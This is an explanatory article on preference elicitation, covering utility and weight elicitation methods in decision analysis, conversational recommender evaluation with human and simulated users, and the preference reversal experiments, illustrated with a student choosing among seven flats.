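# Preference elicitation in decision analysis and conversational recommender systems, and what it teaches about AI assistants

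## Asking people what they want: the basic ideas

Preference elicitation means asking a person questions, or watching their reactions, to choose or recommend something for them. Decision analysts, who help people and organisations work through hard choices, developed the first methods in the mid-twentieth century. Market researchers and the builders of recommender systems (programs that suggest films, products or flats) later added their own. AI assistants built on language models now face the same task whenever a request leaves something unspecified, but it is unsettled how much of the earlier experience applies to them.

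Suppose a student types "find me a flat near the university" to such an assistant. She has named one thing that matters and given no numbers. A good choice also depends on how much rent she can pay, what she counts as near, whether she owns any furniture, and how she would trade one of these against another, such as whether she would pay an extra 100 francs to live three minutes closer. The assistant can look up rents and distances but not her preferences, so it has to ask, guess, or show her a few flats and see how she reacts. Guessing has consequences because some assistants can already do more than suggest flats. According to Google's help page *Find rental properties & book tours on Zillow with Gemini Apps*, a user can have the assistant Gemini search the listings site Zillow and book viewings.

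### The elicitation loop

All the methods follow the same loop. The system or a human interviewer asks something, gets an answer, updates a picture of the person, and then either asks again or acts. Asking can mean posing a question about money in an interview, offering a choice between two flats, or showing a flat on a screen for the person to criticise.

A system usually represents a person's preferences in one of two ways. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility* (2026) uses the set of all possible preferences that fit the answers so far, and each answer removes part of the set. This works cleanly only if nobody ever answers wrongly, which the paper assumes. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) uses a probability distribution. Each answer makes some possible preferences more likely and others less likely, so the method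 can allow for wrong answers.

### Attributes, weights and utility

An attribute is a feature on which options differ and about which a person may care, such as rent or distance. A utility function is a rule that gives each option a number, higher for options the person prefers. (Where outcomes are uncertain, the average of those numbers, weighted by the chances, ranks gambles.) The simplest useful form adds up one term for each attribute:

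u(x) = Σ wᵢ vᵢ(xᵢ)

Here x is an option and xᵢ is its level on attribute i, for example a rent of 600 francs. The function vᵢ turns that level into a score, from 0 for the worst level on offer to 1 for the best. The weights wᵢ sum to 1.

A weight measures how much a move from the worst to the best level of one attribute counts compared with the same move on the others, though it is easy to misread as importance in general. In the textbook chapter *Multiattribute value elicitation*, Morton (2017) calls questions about the relative importance of two attributes meaningless unless they refer to such moves. If the most expensive flat leaves the market, the range of rents narrows and the weight on rent should fall, even though the student's tastes haven't changed.

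Adding up the terms also assumes that the value of one attribute does not depend on the level of another, which is not always true. Morton gives the example of a house buyer who would like a park or a swimming pool nearby, but who cares much less about the pool if there is already a park. He suggests replacing both with a single attribute, facilities for exercise. Additive models are still by far the most common in practice, according to *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2012), a paper on models that let attributes interact.

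### Seven flats

*Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (Viappiani, Faltings and Pu, 2006) gives the example of a student choosing among seven places to live.

| Flat | Rent (francs) | Type | Minutes to university | Furnished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 400 | room | 17 | yes |
| o2 | 500 | room | 32 | yes |
| o3 | 600 | apartment | 14 | no |
| o4 | 600 | studio | 5 | no |
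| o5 | 650 | apartment | 32 | no |
| o6 | 700 | studio | 2 | yes |
| o7 | 800 | apartment | 7 | no |

Suppose that only rent and distance matter, and that less of each is better. Option o1 beats o2 and o5 because it is cheaper and closer. Option o4 beats o7 for the same reason, and it beats o3 because it costs the same and is nine minutes nearer. Decision analysts call an option dominated when another is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. That leaves o1 (400 francs, 17 minutes), o4 (600 francs, 5 minutes) and o6 (700 francs, 2 minutes). We can rule out the other four without asking about the student's weights, but the result depends on which attributes count. If she also prefers an apartment to a room or a studio, o3 and o7 are no longer dominated.

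Choosing among the three survivors does require a weight. Let the scores run in a straight line, so that 400 francs scores 1 and 800 scores 0, while 2 minutes scores 1 and 32 minutes scores 0. The utilities then depend on the weight given to rent, with distance taking the remainder:

| Flat | Rent score | Distance score | Utility, rent weight 0.2 | Utility, rent weight 0.4 | Utility, rent weight 0.6 |
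|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | **0.80** |
| o4 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.82 | **0.74** | 0.66 |
| o6 | 0.25 | 1.00 | **0.85** | 0.70 | 0.55 |

The best choice is o6 for weights below about 0.29, o4 for weights between about 0.29 and 0.44, and o1 for higher weights.

Two questions can be enough for the assistant to choose an option for the student. It first asks whether she would pay 200 francs more than the rent of o1 to be 12 minutes closer. If she says yes, o1 drops out. It then asks whether she would pay a further 100 francs to save another 3 minutes. If she says no, o6 drops out and the assistant can propose o4. The assistant still doesn't know her exact weight, but it doesn't need to for this choice. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* defines the goal of automated elicitation as learning enough about a person's preferences to make a good decision.

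### Three problems

The example went smoothly because the student answered both questions, answered them consistently and told the truth. Real people do not always oblige.

Question burden covers the number of questions a person is asked, the time and mental effort they take, and how often people give up. Two questions were enough for three flats with two attributes. With ten attributes, there are nine independent weights and ten scoring functions to find, and the questions are hard to answer. Viappiani and colleagues give a typical one: all else being equal, is it better to have 30 square metres at 60 minutes' distance or 20 square metres at 5 minutes' distance?

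A person's answers are inconsistent when they conflict with each other or with what the person later does. A rental agent interviewed for The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How ChatGPT helped persuade one couple to move to Ardmore from Mexico* (2026) described clients who gave a monthly budget of $6,000 and then insisted on seeing homes that cost hundreds of dollars more. They may have changed their minds, or they may have planned to bargain, since they asked ChatGPT how to negotiate a rent down. If they planned to bargain, their budget was compatible with their interest in the more expensive homes.

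Questions can produce inconsistency too. Viappiani and colleagues imagine a student who wants an unfurnished place and has no preference about its type. Asked to choose between a room, a studio and an apartment, she says "apartment", because apartments are the most likely to be unfurnished. Her answer points to o3 or o7, although she would like the studio o4 best. Other people have no preference to report yet. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) asked 25 people to imagine buying a sweater and answer questions about ten of its features. Each person wanted examples or an explanation for at least one feature before answering.

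A strategic answer is one that a person chooses for its effect on what the system will do, not because it is true. A tenant who could pay 700 francs tells the letting agent that her limit is 600, because she expects the agent to show her flats at the top of whatever range she gives. *Double Agents*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, gives the department-store clerk and the car mechanic as everyday examples of advisers with their own interest in what the customer chooses. Checking answers against each other does little to expose a strategic answer, since a careful tenant will say 600 every time.

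### Measuring burden and the quality of decisions

Researchers measure burden by counting questions and rounds of interaction, timing the answers, and recording who stops and why. Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020) did all of this with a shopping program in *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*. Each participant read a product description, which then disappeared from the screen. They answered yes, no or "not sure" to questions about the product while the program tried to identify it, and they could stop at any time.

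One group of 53 people used a version that silently replaced any wrong answer with the right one. They answered 11.4 questions per product on average, with a median of 7, and spent about seven seconds on each question. When asked afterwards why they had stopped, 14% said they were tired of answering. A second group of 48 used a version that accepted their answers as given, and 12% of those answers were wrong. They answered 21 questions per product on average, and 34% said they had stopped because they were tired. Wrong answers are probably one source of burden, because the program needs more questions to recover from them.

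The error rate varies between studies. In a similar test in *Towards Question-based Recommender Systems* (2020), people answered 15 questions on average and got 95% of them right. Participants in both studies had a definite product in mind, unlike someone starting to look for a flat.

Decision quality is harder to measure, because only the person can say which option is best for them. Researchers usually measure it with the switching test. The person chooses with the system's help, then looks through every available option, and the researcher records whether they change their choice. If they switch, the system had not led them to their favourite. Viappiani and colleagues took the test from consumer research and credit it to Häubl and Trifts's *Consumer Decision Making in Online Shopping Environments* (2000). In that paper's experiment, shoppers in a simulated online store made better purchase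 decisions with less searching when a program listed products based on their stated weights and minimum requirements.

Viappiani and colleagues applied the test to FlatFinder, a search tool for real student housing. Forty students each used two versions of it and then went through all 100 flats. Of the students who started with the plainer version, 45% had found their favourite with it, rising to 80% after they used a version that also showed flats chosen to prompt further wishes. Practice alone does not seem to explain the gain, since students who used the versions in the opposite order went from 72% with the added flats to 67% without them.

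The test has an obvious limit. It needs a list short enough to read to the end, and a person willing to read it.

### Simulated users

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often test a system on simulated users first. A simulated user is a program that answers the system's questions using a preference profile written by the researcher. The researcher therefore knows the right answer in advance, and nobody has to review every option to find it.

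Viappiani and colleagues first tested FlatFinder's methods on 100 simulated users and a catalogue of 160 flats. Each simulated user had seven randomly chosen preferences and stated one at the start. It revealed another only when the screen showed a flat that would become the best choice once that preference was counted. The researchers used the results to pick the most promising method for their study with real students.

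Such programs used to follow fixed rules. Newer ones are language models told to play a customer. *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025) compares one of each kind. A system may do well with simulated users who don't behave like real people. Zou and colleagues pointed out that most simulations in their field assumed people would answer any number of questions and never make a mistake, but their own participants answered only a limited number and made some mistakes.

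Users simulated by language models still behave differently from real people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customers in a standard test of customer-service agents, a role a language model normally plays. On a scale from 0 to 100 for resemblance to human users, people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best of 31 simulated users scored 76.0. The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave all their details at the start, showed little real uncertainty and seldom objected when the agent made an error. The agent also succeeded more often with them than with people.

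The result also depends on which model plays the customer. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, changed only that model and saw the agent's success rate move from 67% to 76%. In their comparison with people in the United States, simulation overstated success on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on the hardest, so a reader cannot correct a simulated result by subtracting a few points.

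### From recommenders to general assistants

Most of these methods were developed for recommending products. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of recommenders built on AI agents, describes the classical recommender as a program that ranks items from a fixed catalogue when someone asks for a recommendation and has no working memory beyond its logs. A general assistant differs from this kind of program in several ways that affect elicitation.

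An AI assistant's tasks are open-ended. The student who asked for a flat may next want help with a letter to her landlord or a plan for moving day. Somebody chose the four attributes in the table of flats, but no designer can list the attributes of everything she might request. Even a single task may have no catalogue of options. In the Philadelphia Inquirer's account, a woman searching from Mexico asked ChatGPT for a quiet, walkable, dog-friendly place with a strong sense of community, and it first suggested three neighbourhoods, not flats. The switching test has no direct equivalent here because there is no complete list to show her afterwards.

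People also tell an assistant what they want in free text, which lets them mention things that ordinary search filters leave out, such as natural light or a nearby laundromat. A person or program must then decide what "a strong sense of community" means and which of two neighbourhoods has more of it. With a form, the designer makes these decisions in advance.

Some assistants keep a memory across conversations, so an answer the student gave in March can shape a search in September, when she may have a job and a different budget. An assistant may also be able to act. Lin and colleagues list actions for agent-based recommenders that include making reservations and adding goods to a shopping cart, as well as asking and explaining. With Gemini, the user still picks the flats and the viewing times and confirms her contact details before the booking goes through. Google says Gemini cannot yet handle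 rental applications or messages to the property manager through Zillow.

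## Decision analysis from 1944: measuring utility by interview

When the student chose among flats o1, o4 and o6, she knew the rent and distance of each. People often have to choose without knowing such details. A landlord may not have set the rent yet, or the university may move her lectures to another campus. To compare risky options, an analyst needs a number for how good each outcome is, which a ranking does not provide. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive these numbers from a person's choices between gambles, and decision analysts later built an interview technique on their result.

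### The standard gamble

The analyst first gives the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. For the student's rent these are 400 and 800 francs, with everything else about the flat held fixed. The analyst then offers her a choice between a certain rent of 600 francs and a lottery in which she pays 400 with probability p and 800 with probability 1 − p. At p = 0.9 she takes the lottery, and at p = 0.5 she takes the certain 600. The analyst varies p between those values until she is indifferent. If that happens at p = 0.7, a rent of 600 francs has a utility of 0.7.

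*Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis* (Abbas, 2010) explains why this probability can serve as a utility. A person who is indifferent between an outcome and a lottery should accept either in place of the other. The analyst can therefore replace each outcome of a risky offer with its equivalent lottery between the best and worst outcomes. The offer then reduces to a single lottery of this kind, whose chance of the best outcome equals the offer's expected utility.

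Suppose a landlord will set the rent after a renovation, with a 50% chance of 400 francs, a 30% chance of 600 and a 20% chance of 800. The expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.71. That is barely better than the 0.7 for a guaranteed rent of 600, although the average rent is only 540. The student dislikes the risk of paying 800 enough to give up most of the expected saving.

Morton notes that the questions require a skill with probabilities that many people lack, and that many find them confusing and irrelevant. Some people also dislike gambling, and many give extra weight to outcomes that are certain, an effect covered by the experiments in the next section. When all the outcomes are certain, the analyst can avoid gambles and ask about strength of preference. In the bisection method, for example, the student names a rent between 800 and 400 francs such that a drop from 800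 to that rent is worth as much to her as a drop from that rent to 400. That rent scores 0.5.

### Keeney and Raiffa's procedure

Utility is much harder to measure when options differ in several attributes. Abdellaoui and Gonzales (2013), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory*, point out that a buyer can easily compare two computers that differ only in brand, but not two that also differ in speed, storage, screen, memory and price. They address this by building the utility function from single-attribute functions, so that each question involves only a few differences. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa explained how to do this in their 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*.

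The analyst and the client begin by listing the client's objectives and choosing an attribute to measure each one. The list should cover everything the client cares about, count nothing twice and stay short.

The analyst then tests for independence. Two attributes are preferentially independent of the rest if the trade-off between them stays the same whatever the levels of the others. The analyst can ask the student how much extra rent she would pay to live ten minutes closer, first for a furnished flat and then for an unfurnished one. If the amount changes, rent and travel time are not preferentially independent of furnishing. Two attributes can also affect each other's value, as the park and the swimming pool did in the previous section.

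Utility independence is the corresponding condition for gambles. An attribute is utility independent of the others if preferences between lotteries on it do not depend on the levels of the others. To test this, the analyst repeats the rent gamble, once for a flat 2 minutes from the university and once for a flat 32 minutes away. If the student is indifferent at p = 0.7 both times, the answers are consistent with utility independence. Abbas warns that the condition is a strong assumption in other settings. For health and wealth, it means that a person's willingness to gamble with money does not change when she falls ill.

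The analyst next uses a separate series of gambles to find each single-attribute function, and then finds the scaling constants that combine them. The constant for rent is the utility of a flat with the best rent and the worst level of everything else. To find it, the analyst uses one more standard gamble, in which the student compares getting that flat for certain with a lottery between a flat that is best on every attribute and one that is worst on all of them.

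If every group of attributes is utility independent of the remaining ones, the overall function takes one of two forms:

additive: U(x) = Σ kᵢUᵢ(xᵢ)

multiplicative: 1 + kU(x) = Π [1 + k kᵢUᵢ(xᵢ)]

Here Uᵢ is the function for attribute i, kᵢ is its scaling constant, and k is determined by the kᵢ. If the scaling constants sum to 1, the additive form holds and the constants are the weights from the previous section. If they sum to more than 1, k is negative, and a good level on one attribute partly makes up for a bad level on another.

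The student's choice between two lotteries shows which form fits. The first offers an even chance of a flat at 400 francs and 2 minutes or one at 800 francs and 32 minutes. The second offers an even chance of a flat at 400 francs and 32 minutes or one at 800 francs and 2 minutes. Each rent and each distance is equally likely in both lotteries, so an additive function gives both the same expected utility. If she prefers the second because it rules out a flat that is bad on both counts, she needs the multiplicative form.

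Independence greatly reduces the number of questions. The counts below assume five levels per attribute and one gamble for each number, with no checks.

| What the analyst can assume | Form | Gambles, 4 attributes | Gambles, 10 attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | any | 623 | 9,765,623 |
| Each attribute is utility independent of the rest | multilinear | 26 | 1,052 |
| Every group of attributes is utility independent of the rest | multiplicative | 16 | 40 |
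| The same, and the constants sum to 1 | additive | 15 | 39 |

The multilinear form requires many questions because it has a separate constant for every combination of attributes. The additive form requires only one fewer question than the multiplicative form, so its main advantage is that it is easier to follow.

The last step is a consistency check. The analyst asks questions whose answers the finished utility function predicts, and revisits any answers that don't match.

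### Ways of getting weights

Many decisions involve no serious uncertainty, and analysts then usually work with an additive function and ask for the weights more directly.

Trade-off questions compare two imaginary options. Suppose the student prefers a flat at 800 francs and 2 minutes to one at 400 francs and 32 minutes. The analyst moves the more expensive flat further away until she likes both equally. If she does so at 14 minutes, the improvement from 32 to 14 minutes is worth as much to her as the whole rent swing from 800 to 400 francs. On a straight-line scale, that improvement is 60% of the full distance swing, so the weights for rent and distance are in the ratio 60 to 100.

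In swing weighting, the student gives that ratio directly. She imagines a flat that is worst on both attributes, at 800 francs and 32 minutes, and says which one she would rather move to its best level. That change, or swing, gets 100 points, and she scores the other swing relative to it. If she gives 100 points to rent and 80 to distance, the weight on rent is 100/180, or 0.56. If she gives 60 to rent and 100 to distance, it is 60/160, or 0.375.

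| Flat | Rent score | Distance score | Utility, points 100 and 80 | Utility, points 60 and 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (400 francs, 17 minutes) | 1.00 | 0.50 | **0.78** | 0.69 |
| o4 (600 francs, 5 minutes) | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.68 | **0.75** |
| o6 (700 francs, 2 minutes) | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

SMART, the Simple Multiattribute Rating Technique, starts with the least important attribute. The client gives it 10 points and rates the others in proportion. If the student gives furnishing 10, rent 30 and distance 50, dividing by the total of 90 yields weights of 0.11, 0.33 and 0.56. The psychologist Ward Edwards describes the technique in a chapter of Bell, Keeney and Raiffa's *Conflicting Objectives in Decisions* (1977). He accepted a straight line between each attribute's worst and best plausible levels, which removes the questions about single-attribute functions. He argued that this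 hardly changes the final scores as long as more of an attribute is always better, or always worse. But when he let 14 people draw their own curves for coastal building projects, 11 drew at least one that changed direction.

Riabacke, Danielson and Ekenberg (2012), in *State-of-the-Art Prescriptive Criteria Weight Elicitation*, report that critics faulted SMART for ignoring the ranges of the attributes. A later version, SMARTS, added swings. But stating the ranges does not fully solve the problem, because people still adjust their weights too little when the ranges change.

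This can change which of the three flats wins. Suppose the analyst had taken the ranges from those flats alone, with rent from 700 to 400 francs and distance from 17 to 2 minutes. The rent swing shrinks by a quarter and the distance swing by half, so a student who gave rent 60 points and distance 100 before should now give them 90 and 100, and o4 still wins. If she repeats 60 and 100, o4 and o6 tie, and if she gives rent any fewer points, o6 wins.

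In Thomas Saaty's analytic hierarchy process (AHP), the client compares attributes two at a time. She says which is more important and chooses a phrase to describe the difference, such as "moderately" or "very much" more important. The method converts each phrase to a number from 1 to 9 and calculates weights from the whole table of these ratios. Riabacke and colleagues note that many researchers doubt the conversion because the same words mean different things to different people.

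Because the client compares every pair, her answers can contradict each other, and the AHP measures by how much:

CR = [(λ − n) / (n − 1)] / RI

CR is the consistency ratio, n is the number of attributes, and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the table of ratios, which equals n when the answers agree perfectly. RI is the average value of the bracketed term for tables filled in at random. By convention, a CR above 0.1 means the client should review her answers. If the student rates rent at twice distance and distance at three times furnishing, she should rate rent at six times furnishing. An answer of three gives a CR of about 0.05, which passes, while an answer of two gives about 0.12, which does not. CR measures only whether the answers agree, so a client can pass with answers that do not reflect what she wants.

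Morton mentions another objection to the AHP, rank reversal, in which adding or removing one option changes the order of two others. Salo and Hämäläinen (2004), in *Preference Programming*, connect it to how the method rescales scores across the listed options. The AHP spread despite such criticism. Wallenius, Dyer and colleagues (2008), in *Multiple Criteria Decision Making, Multiattribute Utility Theory*, found that yearly publications on decisions with several criteria grew 4.2-fold between 1992 and 2006, largely because of the AHP and a family of optimisation methods.

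The methods also differ in how many judgments they need. Riabacke and colleagues give these minimums for N attributes:

| Method | Judgments | With 10 attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking only | N | 10 |
| SMART | N | 10 |
| Swing weighting | N | 10 |
| Trade-off questions | N − 1 | 9 |
| Trade-off questions, every pair checked | N(N − 1) | 90 |
| AHP, every pair | N(N − 1) | 90 |

Ten attributes form 45 pairs, so a count of 90 fits asking two questions about each pair, which attribute matters more and by how much. Riabacke and colleagues consider trade-off questions harder to answer than ratings, although they seem to need the fewest answers without the check. Trade-off questions also tend to give the most important attribute more weight than swing weighting does, so the choice of method can affect the result.

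### What analysts did with contradictions

Analysts expected contradictions and treated them as a reason to talk further. Suppose the student gives distance 100 points, rent 60 and furnishing 50, and later says that the rent swing is worth twice the furnishing swing. The analyst shows her that her points imply a ratio of only 1.2 and asks which answer she wants to change. Edwards built such checks into SMART and wrote that people typically want to revise earlier judgments to fit later ones. MACBETH, a program that works from verbal judgments, flags contradictions such as strongly preferring a to b and b to c but only weakly preferring a to c, and suggests how to fix them.

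Analysts asked clients to revise inconsistent answers partly because no set of numbers can represent circular preferences, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to hot chocolate and hot chocolate to tea. They also believed that revising was useful in itself. Riabacke and colleagues report that many researchers value the insight people gain during the questioning as much as the calculated result. On this view, the analyst helps clients reach the consistency they themselves want.

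The analyst may steer the result by choosing which contradictions to point out, which answer to question first and when to stop. Edwards made a similar complaint about rival methods. In his experience, hypothetical choices bored untrained clients until they rejected the process or accepted "answers suggested by the sequence of questions".

Clients do not always agree to revise inconsistent choices. In another chapter of the same book, the psychologist Amos Tversky describes students and faculty at the Hebrew University whose choices between gambles violated utility theory. Given a chance to revise, most were mildly embarrassed, but very few wanted to change their choices. An analyst who insists on consistency must either press such people to change their choices or work with a utility function that does not fit those choices.

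Edwards's study of coastal planning offers some evidence on how the procedure affects people. Fourteen people involved in decisions about the Californian coast, including two commissioners, several conservationists and a major developer, rated 15 invented applications to build housing. They then built a SMART-style model of their values and rated the applications again, without being told they were the same ones. Edwards compared the eight more conservation-minded participants with the six who leaned towards development. Disagreement between the groups over particular applications accounted for 12% of the variation in the intuitive ratings and 2% in the ratings from their models.

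Edwards concluded that intuitive judges focus on the features they feel most strongly about, and that rating each attribute separately prevents this. But the method may have averaged away differences that mattered to the participants. The pro-development group's model correlated 0.67 with the group's first intuitive ratings and 0.87 with those made afterwards. Building the model may have clarified the group's views or shifted them towards the model. The conservation-minded group showed no such change, and the groups, one of six people and one of eight, were too small to establish which explanation is right.

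Steering can begin before the analyst asks about weights. Montibeller (2018), in *Behavioral Challenges in Policy Analysis with Conflicting Objectives*, warns that participants may add an objective because it favours an option they already support. In the workshops he describes, the analyst both builds the model and acts as neutral facilitator, which makes neutrality important and hard to verify. Analysts can partly guard against steering by asking for the same weight in two different ways and by varying the weights to see whether the recommendation changes. If o4 ranks first across the whole plausible range of weights, it matters little who influenced the exact number.

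### Time, training and fatigue

These procedures were slow. Montibeller describes a two-day workshop for two United Nations agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Health Organization. International experts and policy makers ranked seven categories of dry food, such as cereals and nuts, by the overall impact of their microbiological hazards. They arrived with two criteria, trade and burden of disease, and added two more during the discussion. The analysts elicited swing weights, let the group vary them on a shared screen, and gathered more evidence after the meeting. Edwards's coastal participants each completed seven questionnaires and generally had five days for each. They reported no major difficulty, but they worked on such questions professionally or as campaigners.

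Edwards advised that "eight dimensions is enough, and fifteen is too many", partly because dividing 100 points among fifteen attributes leaves almost nothing for the minor ones. A small extra task can also make answers less stable. Riabacke and colleagues cite a comparison between rating each attribute from 0 to 100 and dividing 100 points among all the attributes. Dividing the points produced less reliable weights when people repeated the exercise, apparently because they had to keep track of how many points they had left.

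Riabacke and colleagues also report that decision makers rarely use decision analysis, even for complex problems. One explanation they give is the time and effort it takes, especially the first time. They expect that even simpler tools will need some training, a facilitator, or both. That may be acceptable for decisions about a power station or a food standard, but a student who wants a flat by September is unlikely to sit through it.

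### Preference programming: stopping before the weights are exact

When exact weights take too much effort to elicit, an analyst can ask for rankings and ranges instead of single numbers. Salo and Hämäläinen call this family of methods preference programming. In these methods, one option dominates another if it is at least as good for every set of weights that fits the client's answers, so the analyst can stop as soon as one option dominates all the others.

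Suppose the student says only that the distance swing matters more to her than the rent swing. Her weight on rent is then below 0.5, and any of the three flats could still be best. If she adds that distance matters 1.5 to 2 times as much, her weight on rent lies between 0.33 and 0.40. Flat o4 is best throughout that range, so the analyst can recommend it without asking for an exact weight.

If she stops after the ranking, the analyst needs a decision rule. One rule is to use the weight in the middle of the range, here 0.25, which favours o6. Another is to choose the flat whose lowest possible utility is highest. That is o4, which never falls below 0.70, while o6 can fall to 0.63 and o1 to 0.50. The section on adaptive questionnaires covers a third rule, minimax regret. Salo and Hämäläinen warn that members of a group may argue for whichever rule favours their preferred option, and advise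 agreeing on the rule in advance.

Ranges do not remove contradictions either. A narrow range is more likely to contradict earlier answers, while a wide one may not eliminate any options. An analyst can wait for a contradiction and ask the client to withdraw an answer, or can show her before each question which answers would fit what she has already said. The second approach avoids awkward corrections but makes it harder for her to discover that an earlier answer was wrong. A range is also not always less work than a single number, since the client has to give two numbers.

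Salo and Hämäläinen use a simple mathematical model to show when incomplete answers are good enough. The client gives an upper bound on the ratio between two weights, and the analyst uses it to pick an option. A more accurate bound reduces the expected loss from a poor choice but takes more effort to obtain. If the extra effort is great enough, the sum of effort and expected loss is lowest when the analyst stops while the weights are still uncertain. The same reasoning supports a general rule of asking another question only if the expected improvement in the decision is worth at least as much as the effort of answering. But estimating that improvement requires assumptions about the client's likely answers, and Salo and Hämäläinen accept that collecting these in full would take too much work.

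They expect preference programming to help most when there are many options and the client's preferences are fairly precise, because even rough information about the options can then rule out many of them. The analyst can keep detailed questions for the few that remain. It helps least when a few options are very similar, since wide ranges will seldom separate them.

The evidence for this is mostly theoretical. In simulations, rules based on middle values lost less on average than rules based on extremes. Salo and Hämäläinen note that this result may partly reflect the design, since the simulated ranges were spaced evenly around the true ratios and real people's ranges may not be. They also list applications to energy policy, traffic planning and nuclear emergencies. These applications show that decision makers can work with ranges, but not whether they would have chosen better after a full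 assessment.

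## Experiments from 1971: answers that depend on the question

An analyst can usually ask about the same preference in more than one way. To compare flats o1 and o4, the analyst can ask the student which one she would take, or what rent would make o4 as good as o1. A student who answers 650 francs should choose o4 over o1 when o4 costs 600. The assumption that equivalent ways of asking reveal the same preference is called procedure invariance. The consistency checks in the previous section rely on it, because they treat a mismatch between two answers as a slip the client can correct. In 1971 psychologists began to report mismatches that were too common, and too consistently in one direction, to be slips.

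### Two bets in a Las Vegas casino

Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (1971), reported three experiments in which people chose between pairs of bets and later priced each bet separately. People often chose one bet but put a higher price on the other. To see whether this also happened outside the laboratory, Slovic and Lichtenstein set up a game on the balcony of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, with a professional dealer and players who risked their own money (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972). Forty-four people, including seven Las Vegas dealers, completed 53 games, each lasting one to four hours.

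In the first part of the game, players chose between two bets at a time. One bet in each pair offered a good chance of a modest win, and the other a small chance of a large one. This is a typical pair:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Win | Chance of losing | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11/12 | 12 chips | 1/12 | 24 chips |
| Long shot | 2/12 | 79 chips | 10/12 | 5 chips |

Both bets pay 9 chips on average (11/12 × 12 − 1/12 × 24 for the safer bet, and 2/12 × 79 − 10/12 × 5 for the long shot).

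In the second part, players saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. The dealer then spun a roulette wheel to set an offer. If the offer was at least as high as the player's price, the player sold the bet at the offered amount. Otherwise, the player had to play it. Because the wheel set the offer, naming an inflated price could only make the player miss an offer worth accepting.

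Players chose the two bets in the table about equally often. But 87% of those who chose the safer bet put a higher price on the long shot, according to *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic's 1995 review of this research. Over all ten pairs of favourable bets, the figure was 81%, or 185 of 229 choices. When players chose the long shot, they priced the safer bet higher only 10% of the time.

Researchers call this pattern a preference reversal, and it can cost people money. Suppose a player prefers the safer bet but values it at 8 chips and the long shot at 13. An experimenter can sell her the long shot for 13 chips, let her swap it for the safer bet, and buy that back for 8. She has lost 5 chips without playing either bet, and the experimenter can repeat the trades. Slovic reports that some people kept to their answers even though this made them "money pumps".

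Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether players had set high prices simply because they enjoyed gambling and wanted to avoid having to sell their bets. They used ten pairs of unfavourable bets, which players would normally pay to get rid of. With these bets, enjoying gambling should have worked against reversals, but the predicted reversal still appeared in 76% of the cases where it was possible. The researchers had to exclude 182 of the 530 pairs of answers, mostly because a player had treated one bet as good and the other as bad, so this evidence is somewhat weaker.

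### Attempts to make the effect disappear

If people's preferences depend on how someone asks, economists cannot infer those preferences from choices or prices without knowing the question. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (Grether and Plott, 1979, reprinted in 2012), David Grether and Charles Plott tested the effect with experiments they said were "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics".

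Grether and Plott listed thirteen criticisms and possible flaws in the earlier work. Participants might not have cared enough about the outcome, so Grether and Plott added special incentives. Participants might have had no preference between two bets and picked one at random, so they allowed "indifferent" as an answer. They also tested whether people named selling prices strategically, as if bargaining. They even had economists run the experiment, in case people had behaved oddly because psychologists were running it, and they still found the reversals after all these changes.

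Slovic's review also covers later attempts by other economists. Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel raised the face value of the prizes and still found many reversals. Reilly put the money on a desk in front of each participant and increased the possible losses. He found somewhat fewer reversals than Grether and Plott had, but still a substantial number.

### Diagnosing the contradiction

A reversal can arise in two ways. The person's preferences may be intransitive, meaning that they run in a circle, as with the tea, coffee and hot chocolate in the previous section. Or her preferences may be transitive but her prices may not match her choices, which is a failure of procedure invariance. In *The Causes of Preference Reversal*, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) separated these explanations by adding a third option, a sum of cash between the person's two prices.

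The player in the earlier example chooses the safer bet over the long shot, but prices the safer bet at 8 chips and the long shot at 13. The researchers would ask her to choose between each bet and a certain amount, such as 10 chips. Her prices imply that she should take the long shot over the 10 chips, and the 10 chips over the safer bet.

| Long shot or 10 chips? | Safer bet or 10 chips? | Diagnosis |
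|---|---|---|
| 10 chips | 10 chips | She overpriced the long shot |
| Long shot | Safer bet | She underpriced the safer bet |
| 10 chips | Safer bet | She did both |
| Long shot | 10 chips | Her choices run in a circle |

Between 40% and 50% of responses were reversals, about the usual rate. Of the reversals that the test could classify, only 10% were intransitive and 90% violated procedure invariance. Overpricing of the long shot alone accounted for nearly two-thirds of the classified reversals. "Overpricing" here means only that the price was inconsistent with the choice, not that the choice was right and the price wrong.

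Most researchers accepted this diagnosis for three decades, but Li and Loomes (2022) dispute it in *Revisiting the diagnosis of intertemporal preference reversals*. They point out that the test discarded just under half of the reversals, because it requires the preset cash sum to fall between the person's two prices. It also could not detect whether someone had overpriced the safer bet or underpriced the long shot.

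Their own experiment used delayed payments, which Tversky and colleagues had also studied. Participants chose between £1,600 in 18 months and £2,500 in five years, stated the immediate sum they considered equal in value to each, and chose between each and a series of immediate sums. The researchers asked every question four times, well spaced out, to allow for changeable answers. All the payments were imaginary.

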